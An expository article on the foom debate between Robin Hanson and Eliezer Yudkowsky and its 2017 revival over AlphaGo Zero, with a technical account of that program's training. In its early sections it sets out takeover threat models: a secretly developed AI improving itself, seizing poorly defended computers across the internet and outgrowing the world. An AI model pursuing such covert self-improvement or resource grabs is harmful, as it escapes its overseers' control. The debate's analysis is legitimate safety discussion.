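# The 2017 revival of the Hanson–Yudkowsky foom debate after AlphaGo Zero

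## The 2008 debate and how it reopened in October 2017

The foom debate is a long-running disagreement between the economist Robin Hanson and the artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over how advanced AI will arrive. It began in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they then shared. They debated whether one small AI system could, in weeks or less, go from being less capable than a person to being more capable than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky saw strong reasons to expect this, while Hanson thought it possible but very unlikely. In October 2017 DeepMind, a London AI laboratory in the Google group, published AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky argued that the result favoured his side, and Hanson replied that it was very little evidence either way.

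Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and has written on prediction markets and the economics of machine intelligence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on making advanced AI safe. MIRI published most of the record as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which contains the blog posts, the transcript of a live debate in 2011 and some later commentary. According to a summary in the book by the writer Kaj Sotala, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky gave more than 10% (p. 507).

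The answer affects how people should prepare. If one system outgrows everything else, its goals determine what happens next, so Yudkowsky concluded that its builders must get those goals right before they switch it on. Hanson argued that if ability instead grows across a whole economy, developers and their insurers would have reason to test for harm and to slow down where they feared it. He compared this to requiring the owner of a dangerous dog to show that he can pay for the damage it does (p. 353).

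### What Yudkowsky meant by foom

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A foom is a takeoff that is rapid and local, meaning it happens inside one system or team rather than across the economy. In Yudkowsky's fullest definition (p. 403), an AI reaches a point where it can make strong, sustained improvements to itself. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, until it is vastly more capable and close to the limits of its hardware. He placed that point at or well before the stage where the AI could write its own textbook of AI theory.

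Yudkowsky thought his argument would still hold if the foom took two years instead of a week. A 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century (p. 403). Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that a project could keep a secret for two years, and that the foom would still be local (p. 408).

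The definition is based on an argument about feedback. Natural selection built brains, and brains built science and technology, but neither product did much to redesign the process that had made it (pp. 59–62). An AI that rewrites its own design would create that feedback, which is what "recursive self-improvement" means. Yudkowsky's simplest illustration was a bond (pp. 258–259). An investor who spends the interest earns *y* = *m*·*t*, a straight line. One who reinvests it has d*y*/d*t* = *m*·*y*, whose solution is the exponential *y* = e^(*mt*). Computing power already grows exponentially with human researchers whose brains stay the same, so he expected steeper growth once the researchers run on the improving computers. In a toy model of such a civilisation he wrote d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*) and reaches infinity at the finite date *t* = *C* (p. 364). He did not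 take the infinity literally and said that real life would contain too many jumps and bottlenecks for quantitative prediction (p. 268). He concluded from the mathematics that a process feeding on itself should either fizzle out or explode, because smooth, moderate growth would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, a condition he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole" (pp. 249, 259).

Self-improvement was the main reason Yudkowsky gave for expecting a sudden jump, but he gave several others. An AI that was improving itself too slowly to matter might take over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rent more of them. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it improve only ten times faster, that could push it past the threshold for a sudden jump, as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction without any change in the physics (pp. 261–263). The design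 of minds might also have a threshold, where adding the last part makes the whole machine far more powerful (pp. 259–260).

Yudkowsky also wrote that his analysis ruled out programmers pushing an AI up to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, with the AI continuing to get smarter at a smooth pace and no explosion (p. 275). He allowed that programmers might bring an AI smoothly up to average human ability, but said this would count against him to some degree.

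### Hanson's alternative

Hanson opened the November 2008 exchange with UberTool, an imaginary company that makes tools to improve its other tools, keeps the best of them to itself, and plans to stay closed until it can burst out and dominate most industries (pp. 3–4). He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had foreseen tools that speed up the making of better tools, and he had a skilled team and years of work behind him. But his team displaced almost nothing, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and dispersed (pp. 6–10). Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of makers and users (p. 10).

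Hanson's wider evidence came from economic history, in which he counted three occasions when the world's capacity to grow jumped suddenly and stayed high: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry (p. 501). Humans displaced their rivals almost completely. The first farmers had to share the gains with neighbours who copied them, and Edinburgh, an early centre of the Industrial Revolution, gained some advantage without taking over the world (pp. 439–440). He thought another jump might well come within a century and make global growth two or three orders of magnitude faster than today's (p. 354). He guessed that the economy would then double every week to every month (p. 367); Yudkowsky put the current doubling time at sixteen years (p. 360). Hanson expected software copies of scanned human brains, or "ems" (short for emulations), to arrive before AI written from scratch, but he applied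 the same reasoning to both.

Yudkowsky set out the AI version of this picture as he understood it, warning that he might be attacking a straw man (pp. 275–276). In it, many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills with one another. No single AI can do everything a person does, but together with their owners they improve very fast, and the benefits reach a whole network of suppliers and customers. In his own, shorter version (p. 355), Hanson imagined a large community of developers with real customers and common standards, whose AIs improve mainly by accumulating more and better knowledge. The AI sector as a whole might then grow very quickly, but it would be hard to picture one project "zooming vastly ahead of others".

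Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that an economy full of AIs could grow at an unprecedented pace, but they disagreed about whether the growth would stay inside one system. Hanson wrote near the end of the 2008 exchange that "the real sticking point seems to be locality" (p. 355), and he repeated the point in the live debate three years later (pp. 451–452, 490).

### The points in dispute

Several narrower questions underlay the question of locality, and Hanson mostly framed them with two terms. "Architecture" meant the basic design of a mind, its most important and least modular features, while "content" meant the many small modular things it contains (p. 355). The table gives each man's answers, with page references to Hanson and Yudkowsky.

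| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Does a mind owe its power to architecture or content? | Mostly to architecture, and good architecture comes from deep insights (p. 406). | Mostly to content. Architecture matters, but not enough to produce vast growth (pp. 355, 446). |
| How many insights stand between today's AI and a powerful one? | Probably about ten more large ones (p. 445). One or two might be enough for a decisive lead (p. 450). | Very many small ones. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would give only a factor of a million, nowhere near enough (p. 355). |
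| Can AIs share what they learn? | Hardly, if their designs differ, so improvements stay where they arise (pp. 278–281). | Yes. Common standards and leaks spread improvements, and loners rarely beat groups that share (pp. 341, 485). |
| What separates humans from chimpanzees? | A small change in brain design that opened an enormous gap in ability (pp. 259–260, 447–448). | The power to pass on and build up culture, which needs no great advantage in brain design (pp. 455, 495). |
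| What does self-improvement add? | A feedback loop of a new kind, which makes growth either stop or explode (pp. 249, 251). | One more factor among dozens. Such loops usually add up to ordinary exponential growth (pp. 354–355, 503). |

The dispute over content was sharpest over Cyc, a project in which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his colleagues wrote common-sense facts into a database by hand. Lenat had earlier built EURISKO, the self-improving program that Yudkowsky most admired, and had concluded from it that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible (pp. 225–227). Yudkowsky replied that Cyc consisted almost entirely of "fake knowledge", sentences that the machine could store but not understand (p. 228). Neither man was describing what later worked, since Cyc relied on hand-entered facts and Yudkowsky was dismissive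 of neural networks that solve problems in ways their builders cannot explain (pp. 344–345).

The line between "content" and "architecture" was also unclear. Hanson counted as content anything inside a design that helps it direct its attention well, including good starting assumptions about what patterns to expect (p. 342). In 2011 he said he would call most of what could make a head more powerful "content", where Yudkowsky might call it "architecture" (pp. 454–455). A program that starts with no facts but a well-chosen way of learning can therefore support either side, depending on who classifies its parts.

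### From the live debate to AlphaGo

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person for ninety minutes at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, in June 2011, almost certainly on Wednesday 29 June. LessWrong, the discussion site to which Yudkowsky had moved his writing, gives the date as Wednesday 30 June, but 30 June was a Thursday. Hanson also wrote that the debate was on Wednesday, in an account dated Sunday 3 July (p. 493).

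The motion was that whoever first sets off an intelligence explosion will soon hold a far bigger share of the resulting world than the pioneers of farming or industry held of theirs (p. 493). Yudkowsky, arguing in favor, described a programming team with "a brain in a box in a basement", which combines a few insights of its own with published ones and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself (p. 436). Hanson compared this to the James Bond villain who invents an arsenal on a private island, and said that real innovation seldom comes from so few people in one place (pp. 438–439). Late in the evening, Hanson compared intelligence to New York, which is a good city because of thousands of little things, while Yudkowsky thought it was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function (p. 487).

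Before the debate the audience favoured the motion 45 to 40, and afterwards it opposed the motion 33 to 32, with many more undecided (p. 492). Hanson made little of his win because he thought people with contrarian positions usually gain votes in such debates (p. 493). In a written account a few days later, he argued that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, and that the big recent successes also owed much to combining many small contributions. He gave new architecture "only small credit" for those recent successes (pp. 497–498).

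Progress in computer Go cast some doubt on that judgement. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that the progress in Go confirmed his side of the debate. Hanson discussed it with him there, then replied on *Overcoming Bias*, arguing that innovation is rarely very "lumpy", his word for progress that comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones.

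### The exchange of October 2017

After AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky again posted on Facebook, and Hanson replied in the comments. Hanson later dated the post to 17 October 2017, which is probably a day or so too early, because *Nature* published the AlphaGo Zero paper on 18 October and Yudkowsky already gives the program's hardware and training time and mentions that other people had drawn the same conclusion.

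MIRI reposted the text on its site on 20 October as Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). It also appeared on LessWrong. GreaterWrong (2017), an alternative viewer for that site, lists it at 2:18 a.m. on 21 October. The dates may differ only because of time zones. The repost left out Hanson's Facebook replies, so a day later he wrote a new answer for LessWrong.

Yudkowsky's thesis was that a program which threw away all human Go knowledge, used a simpler design than its predecessors and played better than any of them was evidence for his position over Hanson's. He added that people need not wait for self-improving or generally intelligent machines to learn how fast ability can rise and how much algorithms matter. From the one result Yudkowsky drew three inferences:

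1. Accumulated human knowledge is a weak barrier to rapid gains by AI. Players had developed Go openings and tactics over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero did better without them.
2. A single laboratory can pull far ahead. DeepMind did not need a market of specialised firms to supply the components, and if others could not copy the program, the reason was either Google's special chips or expertise that DeepMind kept in-house.
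3. Ability can jump without self-improvement. Programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human in about two years, because people improved and simplified the architecture.

The third inference counts against Hanson only if the second holds, because he too had predicted very fast growth for an AI economy as a whole. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing against itself. He also admitted that he had not expected AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He took this as a sign that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own view was.

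Hanson argued that AlphaGo Zero added one more simple, general tool to a long line of them, and that such tools have always given superhuman results on particular tasks without coming near general intelligence. He said that work as broad as the world economy's takes complicated combinations of many tools, so one capable program that relies mainly on a single tool is little evidence of whether its makers could outgrow everyone else. He conceded that both views were hard to prove wrong.

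## How AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and what it was given

Yudkowsky and Hanson drew opposite lessons from AlphaGo Zero, and both lessons depend on how much of its skill the program learned and how much DeepMind built in. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., *Nature*, 2017) describes the method in detail and reports how much several of its parts contributed.

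In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The game has far too many possible continuations for a computer to examine them all. The first versions of AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks. A policy network, trained on the moves of human experts, proposed moves, and a value network estimated who would win. These versions also used rollouts, fast games played to the end from a given position to see who wins.

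AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero merged the two networks into one, dropped the rollouts, and learned only from games against itself.

### One training cycle

The network starts with random settings. For any board position *s* it produces two outputs. The first, *p*, is a list of probabilities for the 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass). The second, *v*, is a forecast of the result on a scale from −1, meaning the player to move will lose, to +1, meaning that player will win. Training then repeats four steps:

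1. The program searches. It runs 1,600 simulations from the current position, each of which follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that new position once, and the program uses the resulting *v* to update the average score of every move along the line.
2. The program plays. It converts the number of simulations that went through each move into a new list of probabilities, *π*, and picks its move from that list. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner, *z*, which is +1 or −1.
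3. The program trains the network on positions from recent games, so that *p* moves towards *π* and *v* moves towards *z*.
4. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. It takes over the production of games only if it wins more than 55% of them.

The cycle improves the network because *π* is usually a better guide than *p*. The search takes into account what follows each move, while *p* is only the network's first estimate. Training brings that first estimate closer to the result of 1,600 simulations, so the next search starts from a better network. In AlphaGo Fan, by contrast, DeepMind added the tree search only after it had trained the networks. AlphaGo Lee was an intermediate step, since its value network learned from games that AlphaGo had played against itself.

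To vary its games, the program picks each of the first 30 moves at random in proportion to *π*, and after that it always plays the move with the most simulations. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that any legal move might be tried.

### The formulas, with one position as an example

At each point in a simulation, the program takes the move *a* with the highest value of *Q*(*s*,*a*) + *U*(*s*,*a*), where

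*U*(*s*,*a*) = *c* · *P*(*s*,*a*) · √(Σ *N*(*s*,*b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*))

*N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of earlier simulations that took move *a* from position *s*, and Σ *N*(*s*,*b*) is the total for all the moves *b* available there. *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the average forecast from the positions those simulations reached. *P*(*s*,*a*) is the probability that the network initially gave the move. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores, and DeepMind did not publish its value. *Q* is therefore high for moves that have turned out well, while *U* is high for moves that the network rated as probable or that the search has rarely tried.

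Suppose a position has only three sensible moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and take *c* = 1. After 16 simulations, A has had 10 with an average of 0.10, B has had 5 with an average of 0.30, and C has had 1 with an average of 0. The square root of 16 is 4, so the totals are:

| Move | *Q* | *U* | *Q* + *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.6 × 4 / 11 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
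| B | 0.30 | 0.3 × 4 / 6 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

The next simulation goes through B, although the network had ranked A higher. If it ends in a position that the network rates at 0.60, B's average rises to (5 × 0.30 + 0.60) / 6 = 0.35. The search would return to C if C still had only one simulation when the total reached 400, because its *U* would have grown to 0.1 × 20 / 2 = 1.0.

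If the averages stay at 0.10, 0.35 and 0, the 1,600 simulations will divide into about 90 for A, 1,500 for B and 10 for C. This gives *π* = (0.056, 0.938, 0.006), so the search has raised B's probability from 30% to 94%. Suppose the program plays B and wins the game, so *z* = +1.

Training then reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs were from these targets:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π*ᵀ log *p* + *c*′‖*θ*‖²

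The first term is the squared error in the forecast. The second, called the cross-entropy, multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move and adds up the results. With the minus sign in front, it is large when the network gave little chance to the move that the search preferred. In the third term, *θ* stands for all the network's adjustable numbers and *c*′ is a small constant, 0.0001, which discourages extreme settings. (Silver and colleagues write this constant as *c*, but it has nothing to do with the *c* in the search.)

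If the network forecasts *v* = 0.1 in this position, the first term is 0.9² = 0.81. The second is 1.17, so the loss is 1.98 without the small third term. Suppose many small adjustments change the network's outputs to *p* = (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) and *v* = 0.3. Both terms are now 0.49, and the loss is 0.98. The network now gives B the highest probability before any search begins.

### Learning from random play

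It is not obvious why this works from a random start, when the search only averages meaningless forecasts. The blog post *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* (2017) offers a plausible explanation. Reliable information comes from the results of finished games and from the few simulations that reach the end of a game. The forecasting half of the network therefore learns first, probably starting with the crude fact that the player with more stones on the board tends to win. The search then finds moves that capture stones, and the half that proposes moves learns to suggest them.

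The games DeepMind published fit this account. After three hours of training, the program captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its play showed the basics of territory, influence and judging which groups of stones would survive. It rediscovered standard human corner sequences, called joseki, and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. But it learned ladders, long zigzag captures that people learn among their first lessons, much later in its training.

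### Match results and ratings

DeepMind reported two training runs. The first used a network of 20 "residual blocks", the layered units that make up the network, and produced 4.9 million games in about three days. This version overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, with the same two-hour time limits as in the match against Lee Sedol. The second run used a network of 40 blocks and produced 29 million games in about 40 days. This version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

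Yudkowsky conflated two versions of AlphaGo Zero when he described a program that became superhuman after three days and was the strongest AlphaGo yet. Three days of training were enough to far surpass the AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, but the version that beat AlphaGo Master trained for 40 days.

DeepMind also rated the programs on the Elo scale, based on a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. In the table, GPUs are graphics chips, which suit neural networks well, and TPUs (Tensor Processing Units) are chips Google designed for neural networks.

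| Program | How it learned | Hardware used to play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then more self-play | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then AlphaGo Zero's method | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Self-play only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The formula 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)) converts a rating gap to an expected win rate. A gap of 200 points gives 76%. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over Master gives 87%, close to the 89 of 100 games it won, and its lead of 1,446 over AlphaGo Lee gives 99.98%. Silver and colleagues print the formula with *e* in place of 10, but this must be a slip, because a 200-point gap would then give only 62%, and they say it gives 75%.

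Ratings from games between related programs can be too high, so DeepMind included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human strength. However, neither of the two strongest programs played a person in this tournament, so their margin over the best humans is an extrapolation.

### Human games, network design and search

AlphaGo Zero differed from its predecessors in several ways, so the match results alone cannot show why it was stronger. DeepMind ran three comparisons that separate some of the causes.

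The first was between human games and self-play. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict moves from amateur games on KGS, an online Go server. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in games it had not seen, a record at the time. On professional games it predicted 54.3% of moves, against 49.0% for the network that had learned from three days of self-play. Yet the self-play program was the stronger player within 24 hours. It was also better at forecasting who had won the professional games, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (One sentence in the authors' manuscript has this the other way round, but the figures are in their own table.)

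This comparison does not show that human games would hold back a program that keeps learning, because the second network only imitated amateurs and never improved through self-play. AlphaGo Master is better evidence because it started from human games and then used AlphaGo Zero's learning method and network design. Master was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was only 327 above Master. Dropping the human games may not account for all 327 points, since Master also kept the hand-made input features and the rollouts. Yudkowsky was right that the program could play better than before without human games, but Master had already made most of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee while still using them.

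For the second comparison, DeepMind trained four networks of different designs on the same two million games, all from an earlier AlphaGo Zero run, and gave each the same search. Switching from AlphaGo Lee's plain layers to residual layers added over 600 Elo points, and a 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games. In a residual network, each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, which makes very deep networks trainable. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600 points, partly because one network runs faster than two, and partly because learning both tasks together forced the network to find features useful for both.

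These large gains from design alone are the most direct support in the *Nature* article for Yudkowsky's emphasis on architecture. However, DeepMind took residual layers from image recognition research rather than inventing them for Go.

In the third comparison, DeepMind removed the search and had the network play the move to which it gave the highest probability. The network alone had a rating of 3,055, just below AlphaGo Fan, which had used a full search and 176 GPUs to beat a professional. The network had clearly learned a lot, but the search added 2,130 points, a gap at which the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. Yudkowsky's description of AlphaGo Zero as "built entirely out of neural nets" is therefore wrong. AlphaGo Zero had no hand-made features for recognising Go patterns, but a search procedure written by people chose every move, both in training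 and in matches.

### What DeepMind built in

Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge of Go that the program used. Together with the search, which they described separately, it came to this:

- The rules. The program knew every legal move and could work out exactly which position would follow, so it had a perfect simulator of the game. It could also score any finished game without error, using a precise version of the rules that works even when territory is still open.
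- The shape of the board. The network received the position as a 19-by-19 image, with the seven previous positions and the colour to play. Its convolutional layers apply the same pattern detector at every point, which suits a game where a local pattern means much the same wherever it occurs.
- The board's symmetries. A Go position keeps its value when someone rotates or reflects it, so each position yields eight equivalent ones. DeepMind used these as extra training examples and also turned positions at random before the network evaluated them.
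- The search method. Researchers had developed Monte Carlo tree search for Go more than a decade earlier. DeepMind tuned its settings automatically with a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again for the 40-day run.

The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to the article's title and its phrase "tabula rasa" (blank slate). In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he treated any mind as the product of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience, but AlphaGo Zero had a good deal of the other three. Marcus added that the team included Fan Hui and ten authors of the first AlphaGo paper, so it knew very well what a Go program requires.

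Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari games from the pixels and the score, without the rules or tree search. He suspected, without evidence, that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go and failed, and he inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra structure. That inference is reasonable, and the 2,130 points that came from search support it.

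Marcus's objection applies more to the words "without human knowledge" than to Yudkowsky's argument. Nothing on the list specifies which moves are good. The program had no opening theory, no proverbs, and not even the rule against filling in its own safe points, which all earlier programs had used. Its design did draw on human knowledge about how to build game-playing programs, and it had an exact model of the world in which it had to act.

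### The hardware behind "4 TPUs"

Yudkowsky opens his essay by stating that AlphaGo Zero "uses 4 TPUs", which is the hardware the finished program used to play its matches. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) also charted only the playing hardware when they presented the program as far more efficient than its predecessors. Training took much more hardware, and Yudkowsky's argument about a single laboratory pulling ahead depends partly on how much.

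DeepMind used 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers to adjust the network. Producing the games took more computation, but the *Nature* article omits the number of machines that did this. The figures for the three-day run allow an estimate. Playing 4.9 million games of about 250 moves each, at 0.4 seconds per move, takes about 490 million seconds of search, or 5,700 days. Finishing in three days required roughly 1,900 simultaneous searches. *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* rounds this to 2,000 TPUs and adds that Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team confirmed the number.

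Another blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, assumes that each search occupied a machine with four TPUs, which would mean several thousand chips. It puts the computing cost of repeating all the experiments in the AlphaGo Zero paper at around $35 million. The earlier estimate is more reliable because a member of the team confirmed it, but by either estimate, training used hundreds of times more hardware than the four chips in Yudkowsky's opening sentence.

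AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design than its predecessors, but training it took an enormous amount of computing by the standards of 2017. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first AI models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, over ten times as many as any model before them. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts AlphaGo Zero's training computation at 300,000 times that of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that trained on two GPUs in under a week. Multiplying OpenAI's figure for AlexNet by 300,000 gives about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, so the two estimates agree.

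### Christiano's reading of the program as a model for alignment

Yudkowsky also wrote that AlphaGo Zero learned by "Paul-Christiano-style capability amplification". Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. DeepMind had not taken the method from him, but he had drawn the comparison himself on 19 October 2017, the day after the *Nature* article came out. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) presented the program as a working example of a structure he hoped to use for safety.

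His scheme starts with a weak system, A, that answers quickly. Amplification means calling A many times and combining the results, which gives better answers than a single call. The next step trains A to give those better answers directly, and the process repeats. In AlphaGo Zero, A is the network and amplification is the tree search. Outside Go, A might answer questions, and amplification might mean splitting a hard question into parts, asking A about each one, and combining the replies.

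Christiano was interested in this because ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, and nobody knows how to write a reward that captures everything people care about. A system built like AlphaGo Zero instead moves towards a point where further amplification no longer changes its answers. If each round of amplification preserved the system's aims, the final system could be powerful and safe. He did not think tree search would preserve them in the real world, where it would push a simple goal too far, but he thought letting a well-meaning system "think longer" might.

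Readers of a later repost pointed out that the training step could introduce new faults, and one considered making that step safe the hardest part of the plan. Another noted that a game of Go always ends with a winner, even when both sides play badly. Training can therefore check the network's predictions against actual results, while a system that learns to match its own amplified answers may have no such check.

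Christiano also wrongly described the program's amplification step as tree search plus "using a rollout to see who wins". AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee used rollouts in their search, but when a simulation in AlphaGo Zero reaches a new position, the program uses the network's forecast *v* instead. AlphaGo Zero does play its training games to a finish, but it uses the results only to train the network's forecasts. Christiano's analogy still holds, because the search improves on the network's first answer.

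He also wrote that both of the network's outputs learn by "supervised learning", which usually means learning from examples that people have labelled, while DeepMind called the method pure reinforcement learning. The two descriptions are compatible because the network learns to match targets, and the program produces all of those targets through its own play.

### AlphaZero

In December 2017 DeepMind applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) called the new version AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The program did not use symmetry, because pawns move in only one direction, and it predicted an expected result instead of a win or a loss, because chess games can end in a draw. It also dropped the 400-game test and updated a single network continuously.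 DeepMind used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, except for the amount of exploration noise.

AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game and a board-shaped input. DeepMind used the same method for every game but trained a separate network from scratch for each one.

In the first tests, each side had one minute per move. Against Stockfish, a leading chess program that people had refined by hand over many years, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Against Elmo, a champion shogi program, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8. In Go, it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

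In the final article a year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) used longer games and stronger hardware for the opponents. They reported 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 chess games, with the rest drawn, and wins in 91.2% of shogi games and 61% of Go games against AlphaGo Zero. Counting draws as half a win, the chess score is 57%, a lead of only about 50 Elo points. Draws are common between strong chess programs and make rating gaps look smaller, but the margin over the best hand-built program was much narrower in chess than in Go.

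The training hardware was again far larger than the playing hardware. According to the preprint, 5,000 first-generation TPUs produced the games and 64 second-generation TPUs trained the network. The finished program played its matches on a single machine with four TPUs. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo in under two, and the full runs took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go. The final article gives 16 second-generation TPUs instead of 64, and 13 days for Go instead of 34 hours. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero needed one eighth as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero to reach the same level.

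## Whether a good learning method can replace accumulated human knowledge

Yudkowsky's first inference, from AlphaGo Zero's success without human Go knowledge to the weakness of accumulated knowledge as a barrier, depends on a premise about Hanson. Yudkowsky took him to believe that such stores of knowledge keep an AI from gaining ability rapidly in many fields at once. Even if that is a fair reading, the conclusion follows only if Go knowledge resembles the rest of what people know. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He granted that Go is a closed system, but answered that people had still needed centuries to learn it. He then spelled out what Hanson would now have to assume:

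- The world outside Go contains many facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days.
- People have learned these facts over centuries and handed them down.
- AIs cannot absorb them quickly through good architecture, although people use their own architecture to learn them from one another.

Yudkowsky called this a "world-wrecking assumption" because he thought the world would end if it was false. He asked readers to write it down and watch for evidence against it. Hanson would need every assumption on the list to hold, because an AI could acquire the knowledge either by working it out afresh or by reading what people have written. AlphaGo Zero is evidence only about the first route.

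Yudkowsky had relied on both possibilities in the 2011 debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He pointed out that a laptop runs at about two billion cycles a second and a brain at about two hundred. A machine that did what a brain does, but a million times faster, would fit a year of thought into 31 seconds (p. 451). He also expected the AI in the basement to take in a great deal of existing knowledge from the internet very quickly (pp. 453–454).

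Hanson replied that fast computers had existed for decades without greatly changing economic growth, because innovation depends more on having good ideas and trying them out in the right places (p. 453). He imagined giving some people better brains and leaving them in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because of everything it had built up since language began (p. 449). AlphaGo Zero resembles the isolated learners in this thought experiment, and it won, but everything there is to know about Go was available to it in isolation.

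### Objections from readers in 2017

The most direct objection came from a commenter called entirelyuseless, who argued under the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay that most of what any person knows comes from other people. Someone who has never been to China, for example, can learn facts about it only from what others have said or written. The commenter said a general AI would be in the same position, whereas a Go player can work out everything about the game from the board and the moves.

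This objection refutes the idea that an AI could discard human knowledge in general, but it is a much weaker argument against the idea that an AI could gain ability rapidly. The best move in a Go position follows from the rules, so a program with enough computing power can find it without other information. But no set of rules determines the population of a Chinese city, so an AI has to observe it or learn it from someone who did. People have written down much of what they have observed, though, and a machine can read it faster than a person can.

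Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, had become much more confident over the previous two years in Hanson's account of how humans came to differ from chimpanzees. McCluskey credited *The Secret of Our Success*, in which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that social learning, the ability to learn from others, set humans apart. By McCluskey's summary, three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of tests that resemble IQ tests, and better only at social learning, while adult humans beat adult chimpanzees in many categories but not all. McCluskey asked why, if humans have an important advantage in general intelligence, it is so hard to see at age three.

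One possible answer is that children mature more slowly than chimpanzees, so a comparison at the same age may hide an advantage that appears later. The adult results do not settle the matter either, because adults have had both more brain development and more years of culture. In 2011, Yudkowsky had offered some evidence against a purely cultural explanation. Kanzi, an ape whom researchers raised in human surroundings, picked up surprising abilities by watching them teach his mother, but he did not become a scientist (p. 455). Hanson thought that most animals, chimpanzees included, fail in human society mainly because they lack the social instincts to work with people (pp. 463–464). That might explain why chimpanzees are poor at helping with research, but it explains less well why none of them has contributed an idea.

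Hanson also argued that culture could make such a large difference without a large change in the brain because its benefits stay small until a species has enough to support it, and then grow. Humans had language, free hands and wide ranges, which made their culture more precise and more useful. Chimpanzees could not copy them, so humans, as the first species past the threshold, kept all the gains (p. 495).

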